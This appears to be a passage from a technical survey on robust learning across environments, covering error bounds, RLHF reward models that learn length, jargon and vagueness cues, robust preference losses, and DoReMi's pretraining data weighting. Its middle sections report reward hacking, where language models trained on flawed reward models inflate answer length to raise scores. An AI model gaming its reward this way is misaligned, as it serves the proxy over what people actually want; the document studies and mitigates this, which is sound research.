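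Their measure of difficulty is the domain shattering dimension. A set of environments is shattered if, for every way of splitting it in two, some predictor has an error below τ − α in all environments of one part and above τ in all environments of the other. The dimension D is the size of the largest shattered set. If the only predictors are the colour and shape rules, with τ = 0.3 and α = 0.04, the reversed environment forms a shattered set on its own, because shape succeeds there and colour fails. Neither rule fails in an ordinary environment, so no shattered set can include one, and D = 1.

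Dwork and colleagues prove that minimising the largest error over m random environments gives, with probability 1 − δ,

γ ≤ C·(D·log²m + log(1/δ))/m

for some constant C. They also prove that no method can in general do better than order (D + log(1/δ))/m, for a slightly enlarged family of environments and a slightly stricter threshold. The gap between the two is larger than it looks. If D = 5, all constants are 1 and we ignore δ, the lower bound at 100 environments is 5%, while the upper bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. The upper bound falls to about 4% at 10,000 environments.

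Each environment also needs enough samples to estimate the risk of all predictors at once. The number needed per environment is of order (h + log(m/δ))/ε², where h is the VC dimension, m the number of environments, δ the permitted probability of failure and ε the permitted estimation error. It grows only logarithmically with m. For predictors that may return several labels, *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (2025) similarly requires enough environments to represent the population and enough samples for the estimates to hold in all of them at once.

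D is at most of order h·log(1/α), so any class that ERM can learn from a single source can also meet this goal, given enough environments. D can be far smaller than h. If all the environments are similar in a suitable sense, D is 1, however complex the predictors are.

ERM has no such guarantee. Dwork and colleagues give the example of one predictor with an error of 0.3 in every environment and another with an error of 0 in half of the environments and 0.5 in the rest. ERM picks the second because its average error is lower, at 0.25. If an error above 0.3 counts as failure, this predictor fails in half of new environments, however many environments are used in training. Minimising the largest error across environments would pick the first predictor instead.

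The guarantee does not cover the share γ of environments where the predictor fails, and these may all be small hospitals. It also requires one predictor that is acceptable in every environment, and none exists when the environments are annotators who disagree about the same sentences. Finally, the environments must be drawn at random from the population in which the model will be used, but hospitals that share data for research are often large teaching hospitals.

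### The worst new environment

*Rural Readiness* (2026) drops the assumption that environments are drawn at random and lets an adversary choose them. It proves lower bounds on the total number of training samples that any learner needs, and the bounds grow with the capacity of the predictor class. These bounds hold even in the easier case where a classifier that works in all the training environments is also guaranteed to work in the new one.

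No number of training environments is enough if the new one can be anything, so worst-case guarantees require limits on what may change. In the linear Gaussian model, the stable features keep their relation to the label, and k + 1 sufficiently different environments protect against every shift in the k spurious features. In the population with reversed colours, 59 random environments give only a 95% chance of seeing at least one reversed environment, but two environments with disagreement rates of 10% and 20% are enough for a large V-REx penalty to favour shape. Two are enough under the assumption that the new environment will differ from them in the same way as they differ from each other.

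## Language models trained on text pooled from many sources

Developers of language models pool data from many sources at two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from websites, books, code and other collections. Later, developers often train it to give answers that people prefer, using judgements from many annotators and datasets. At both stages they usually minimise an average loss, although text rarely divides into environments as clearly as patients divide by hospital.

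### A loss on pairs of answers

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with comparisons. For a prompt x, someone picks one answer, y⁺, over another, y⁻. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score R(x, y), and then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. The reward model minimises the average over all comparisons of

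−log σ(R(x, y⁺) − R(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The σ term is the predicted probability that y⁺ wins, under the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons. This is ERM with each comparison as a training example.

Any feature that helps predict the winner can lower this loss. Suppose a reward model uses only length and scores the longer answer higher by m. If the longer answer wins with probability p, the loss is lowest at m = ln(p/(1 − p)). At p = 0.631, the best m is 0.54 and the loss is 0.658, compared with 0.693 for guessing. The reduction is small, but ERM will use length unless other features already provide the same information.

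Answer length is only partly a spurious cue. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that people often favour detailed answers, which tend to be longer. The cue fails when an answer is longer but no more detailed.

### How closely reward models follow length and style

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured the length cue in three datasets. WebGPT contains human judgements of long answers to questions, Stack takes its preferences from upvotes on technical answers, and RLCD consists of synthetic conversations. The table also shows the results when the researchers discarded comparisons until longer and shorter answers won equally often. The correlations are between length and score among eight answers to the same prompt.

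| Dataset | Longer answer wins | Accuracy | Correlation with length | Accuracy, balanced data | Correlation, balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 | 52.6% | −0.13 |
| Stack | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 | 61.9% | −0.09 |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 | 73.1% | 0.62 |

The correlation is highest on WebGPT, where length predicts the winner least well. The reward model there is only 5.8 points more accurate than always picking the longer answer, so it seems to have learned little besides length. During training, its confidence stayed near zero on most comparisons. Most of its confident predictions followed length, as did most of its confident mistakes.

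Balancing resembles group subsampling on Waterbirds, but here it lowered accuracy by 7 to 9 points. Part of that loss may come from training on fewer comparisons, and part from test comparisons that still favour long answers. On RLCD, balancing barely reduced the correlation.

Longer answers usually differ from shorter ones in other ways, so a correlation between length and score can't show that length itself raises the score. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, therefore had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, or vagueness. They compared four reward models with the majority vote of three people on 100 pairs of answers per feature. Averaged over the five features, the models disagreed with the majority on 39.4% of pairs. The presence of the exaggerated feature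 correlated at +0.36 with the models' choices and −0.12 with people's.

The disagreement was above 50% for jargon and vagueness but only about 15% for lists, which people also liked. In a sample of the training data, annotators had chosen the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one answer had a list, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one had jargon. A weak preference in the pooled data can therefore become much stronger in the model.

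### Unfamiliar prompts and annotators

Rewording can lower a reward model's accuracy considerably. RewardBench, a standard test, contains prompts on chat, safety and reasoning, each with a better and a worse answer. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) found that a standard reward model scored 80.6% on RewardBench but 60.0% on reWordBench, which paraphrases the same material or adds irrelevant text. Guessing would give 50%.

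A synthetic experiment in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) shows a more complete failure. The task was to pick the odd one out of five foods. In training, the other four always came from one category, such as fruit, so picking the food that was not a fruit worked as well as finding the odd one out. On a new category, the reward model was often no better than random choice, with an accuracy of about 20%.

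New annotators are a different problem because they may prefer different answers to the same prompt. *PAFO* (2026), which trains separate reward models for groups of users, observes that a model trained on everyone's data tends to learn the majority's preferences. *Beyond the Binary* (2024) concludes that models which treat disagreement between annotators as noise represent diverse preferences poorly. No change to the loss can fix this if the input doesn't identify the annotator, as with the sentiment annotators of Zhu and colleagues.

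### Training a language model on the scores

Even if prompts and annotators stay the same, the answers change once a language model trains on the scores. Developers usually maximise the expected score minus λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model, a measure of how far the new distribution of answers has moved. The exact solution gives each answer a probability proportional to

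(original probability) × exp(R(x, y)/λ).

Singhal and colleagues used λ = 0.04 by default. At that value, if one answer scores 0.1 higher than another, the exact solution multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer relative to the other by about 12. Real training moves toward that solution but doesn't reach it.

The reward model's errors therefore affect the distribution it is tested on. If it overrates long answers, the language model produces more of them, including kinds that were rare in the comparisons the reward model was trained on. A new hospital scanner also changes the images a classifier receives, but that change does not depend on the classifier's errors.

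Singhal and colleagues found that training raised the average length of a model's answers on WebGPT from 100 to 230 tokens (word pieces), while answers in the preference data averaged 169. When they compared scores before and after training among answers of similar length, only 2% of the gain in reward remained on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack.

They also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. On WebGPT, simulated judges preferred the resulting answers to the original model's 56% of the time, almost the same as the 58% for the learned reward. Any preference the judges have for length can't fully explain this result, because the longest of eight answers from the original model won only 48% of the time, even though those answers were longer on average than the ones from length-based training.

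### Robust losses for preference data

The clearest comparison with ERM comes from Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*. Their baseline is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the separate reward model. It applies the pairwise loss to the language model itself, using how much training has raised each answer's log-probability as the score. They add three kinds of protection:

- Group DRO over six groups, which a clustering algorithm formed from the prompts and answers.
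- Small worst-case changes to the numerical representation of each prompt.
- An allowance for a share ρ of the preference labels to be wrong.

The allowance for wrong labels adds ρ·max(M, 0) to the loss, where M is the difference between the two scores. In plain DPO, increasing M always lowers the loss on a comparison. With the extra term, the loss is lowest at M = ln((1 − ρ)/ρ), or about 2.9 when ρ = 0.05, so training is less likely to make the model extremely confident.

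The table gives worst-group accuracy at ranking pairs of answers for a model with 0.5 billion parameters:

| Training | No shift | New mix of groups | Reworded prompts | All shifts combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 77.78% | 76.15% | 76.98% | 76.40% |
| Group DRO only | 77.27% | 76.76% | 78.28% | 76.11% |
| Prompt changes only | 83.77% | 80.43% | 81.05% | 79.65% |
| All three protections | 85.12% | 81.65% | 82.56% | 79.94% |

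Group DRO alone hardly differs from DPO. Across five test conditions and two models, its worst-group accuracy ranged from 0.5 points below DPO's to 1.3 points above, with a mean difference of about 0.3 points. The full method gains 5.5 points when the mix of groups changes but 7.3 points with no shift, so much of the benefit looks like ordinary regularisation. The preferences and shifts were also synthetic, and the larger model had only a billion parameters.

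Group DRO can also reduce average performance. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) proposes a compromise objective that mixes the average group loss with the largest group loss.

*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) uses no groups and guards against any limited reweighting of the comparisons. Its reward model beat one trained with the standard loss on RewardBench, and performance on four sets of reasoning problems improved by 2.4% to 23.4%. The score peaked at a permitted shift of 0.2 and fell for larger values. Choosing 0.2 because of that peak would be a form of oracle selection.

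Invariance penalties need the cue to vary between environments. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) tested IRM on text classification and created this variation by giving each training environment a different strength of spurious correlation. Real preference data may contain less of this variation. If Singhal and colleagues' three datasets were the environments, the rule "longer wins" would have errors of 44.3%, 40.4% and 36.9%. Guessing would score better than this rule under V-REx only if β were above about 310. The datasets also differ in difficulty.

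*Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) applies a causal penalty to reward models and finds that a stronger penalty moves shorter answers up the ranking. This is evidence that the penalty reduces the models' bias towards length, but it does not show that they assess quality more accurately.

### Changing the comparisons instead of the loss

The largest gains on standard tests came from adding training data. Srivastava and colleagues had a language model improve or degrade answers in one respect that matters, such as factual accuracy, and labelled the better version as the winner. They also took pairs of answers, matched each pair with an unrelated question, and labelled the two answers as tied. Since neither answer is relevant to the new question, a reward model has to give both the same score, whatever their length or style.

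Ties weaken a cue without necessarily removing it. For the length-only model at p = 0.631, adding one tied pair per comparison lowers the best m from 0.54 to 0.26. The improved and degraded answers give the model a better cue to use instead.

On RewardBench, the accuracy of a reward model with 9 billion parameters rose from 81.2% to 87.8%, compared with 82.5% for an earlier augmentation method. When the reward models were used to pick the best of 32 answers, a GPT-4 judge rated the new model's pick better in 44.8% of cases and the standard model's in 21.9%, with ties in the rest. The training still minimises an average loss, but over different data and the tied pairs.

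Bharadwaj and colleagues added comparisons in which the losing answer had an exaggerated feature. Disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and RewardBench scores were essentially unchanged. Most of the gain came from vagueness and jargon, where disagreement fell by 22.8 and 17.1 points. It fell by only 3.4 points for length. Disagreement over lists and flattery rose by about 4 or 5 points each, because the models had not overvalued these features and the new data pushed them too far.

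A reward model that scores higher on a fixed test may not produce a better language model. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) describes this as a critical limitation of current reward-model benchmarks, and *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found a negative correlation between RewardBench scores and results after RLHF among the top models. Scores on a newer test, *RewardBench 2* (2025), strongly predict how well a reward model picks the best of several answers. RLHF results also depended on whether the reward model and the language model came from the same family, possibly because a reward model is more reliable on answers like those it was trained on.

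### How DoReMi weights the sources

In pretraining, developers can choose each source's share of the average. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, proposed setting these weights with Group DRO, using small models to save computation:

1. Train a small reference model with default weights.
2. Train a second small model, the proxy, with Group DRO over the sources, and record the average weight that each source receives.
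3. Discard both models and train the large one in the ordinary way on data sampled with the recorded weights.

In step 2, group DRO uses the proxy's loss minus the reference model's loss on each token, with negative differences set to zero. Raw losses would be a poor guide because some text is inherently harder to predict. Suppose the proxy has a loss of 3.1 on chat logs, where the lowest possible loss is 3.0, and 1.6 on software manuals, where the lowest possible is 1.0. Using raw losses would shift weight to the chat logs, even though the loss there can fall by only 0.1. If the reference model's losses are 3.05 and 1.2, the differences are 0.05 and 0.4, so the weight shifts to the manuals.

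The reference model thus supplies the baselines that Arjovsky and colleagues left unspecified. Baselines change only the weights on the environments, which is enough for DoReMi but does little against a spurious feature.

Xie and colleagues tested the method on The Pile, a collection with 22 sources. They used models with 280 million parameters to set the source weights for a model with 8 billion. Setting the weights took 8% as much compute as training the larger model. Average accuracy on five question-answering and word-prediction tasks was 6.5 points higher than with the default weights, and the model matched the final accuracy of the default-weight model in 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. Using only the proxy's loss, or only the reference model's, gave smaller gains.

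General web text rose from 11% of the data to 61%, while scientific papers from ArXiv fell from 10.5% to 0.4%. The loss still fell on all 22 sources. Xie and colleagues suggest that very predictable and very unpredictable text both take few examples to learn, and that learning from the rest carries over to them.

They also compared the proxy with ordinary models of the same size. The losses are per token, so lower is better:

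| Training | Size | Average loss | Loss on worst source | Sources better than default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default weights | 280 million | 2.32 | 2.39 | – |
| Group DRO (the proxy) | 280 million | 2.27 | 2.33 | 19 of 22 |
| DoReMi's weights | 280 million | 2.13 | 2.19 | 22 of 22 |
| Default weights | 1 billion | 1.87 | 1.94 | – |
| Group DRO (the proxy) | 1 billion | 2.02 | 2.11 | 0 of 22 |
| DoReMi's weights | 1 billion | 1.83 | 1.92 | 19 of 22 |

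At a billion parameters, the model trained with Group DRO did worse on every source, including the worst, than a model trained by ERM with the default weights. Ordinary training with the weights Group DRO produced still helped. Xie and colleagues suspect that rescaling the losses works less well than resampling the data. Either way, the results support reweighting the average loss rather than replacing it.

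### Later tests of source weights

DoReMi's published weights transferred poorly in *Efficient Online Data Mixing For Language Model Pre-Training* (2023), giving 0.7% worse perplexity (the exponential of the loss) than The Pile's default weights. A second set of DoReMi weights improved perplexity by 2.6% over the default. The labels on the two sets suggest vocabularies of 256,000 and 50,000 tokens, respectively. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) warns that computed weights can be brittle when the tokenizer or the length of training changes, and finds no method best in general. *Chameleon* (2025) reports that DoReMi's weights were either sensitive to how long the proxy model trained or slow to settle, though Chameleon's own weights carried over from a model with 82 million parameters to one with 1.2 billion.

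According to *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), researchers still regard simple rules, weighting sources equally or in proportion to their size, as strong baselines.

Many newer methods train lots of small models on random mixtures of the sources and fit a regression that predicts performance from the mixture weights. Baniecki, Biecek and Pawelczyk (2026), in *LinMix*, point out that if the random mixtures all lie close to the original one, the regression can't separate the effects of the sources. With better-spread mixtures, they report relative gains of 46% on a programming test and 14% on school mathematics over the usual sampling, which is another mixing method rather than the default weights. Choosing weights with a regression fitted to benchmark scores optimises for known tasks, whereas DoReMi uses no information about them.

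### What counts as an environment

The Pile groups its text into 22 sources according to where it came from. *SampleMix* (2025) instead chooses individual documents by quality and diversity, on the grounds that such sources overlap in content. *Topic Over Source* (2025) weights topics, and Baniecki and colleagues use 288 fine-grained domains. Finer divisions give more control, but Xie and colleagues warn that Group DRO could then put all its weight on a few very hard examples.

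The right way to group the data depends on the failure one wants to prevent. If the groups are preference datasets and longer answers tend to win in all of them, Group DRO does little to discourage a model from favouring length. If the groups are "longer answer won" and "shorter answer won", a rule that favours length fails completely in the second group, much as the colour rule does when groups combine label and colour. However, someone has to suspect that length is a misleading cue before defining those groups. Jian and Yang's clustering does not require anyone to suspect a cue beforehand, but it is not guaranteed to separate examples by a misleading one.

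### Whether broad pretraining makes the objective matter less

A few lines of text usually reveal whether a passage is computer code or a court ruling, so a large model can probably learn to predict each kind of text without compromising between them. This is close to the case in which minimising average loss is enough. The weights given to each source then mainly affect how fast the model learns, which fits DoReMi's results. A stricter test would leave a source out of training altogether. One experiment in *Aioli* (2024) does this by training on papers, books and code and testing on StackExchange.

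Reward models are a counterexample to any stronger claim, because they start from broadly pretrained language models and still learn to favour length and jargon. The results of Srivastava and colleagues allow a rough check on whether their extra data helps less when the starting model is stronger. For a reward model that compares two answers directly, the gain on RewardBench was 16.9 points at 2 billion parameters and 6.6 at 9 billion. For one that scores each answer separately, the gain was nearly the same at both sizes, 6.9 and 6.3 points.

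Few comparisons change only the objective. Jian and Yang's does, but its models are tiny by current standards. It also measures only how well models rank fixed pairs of answers, so it doesn't show how a robust loss would hold up once a language model had trained against it.
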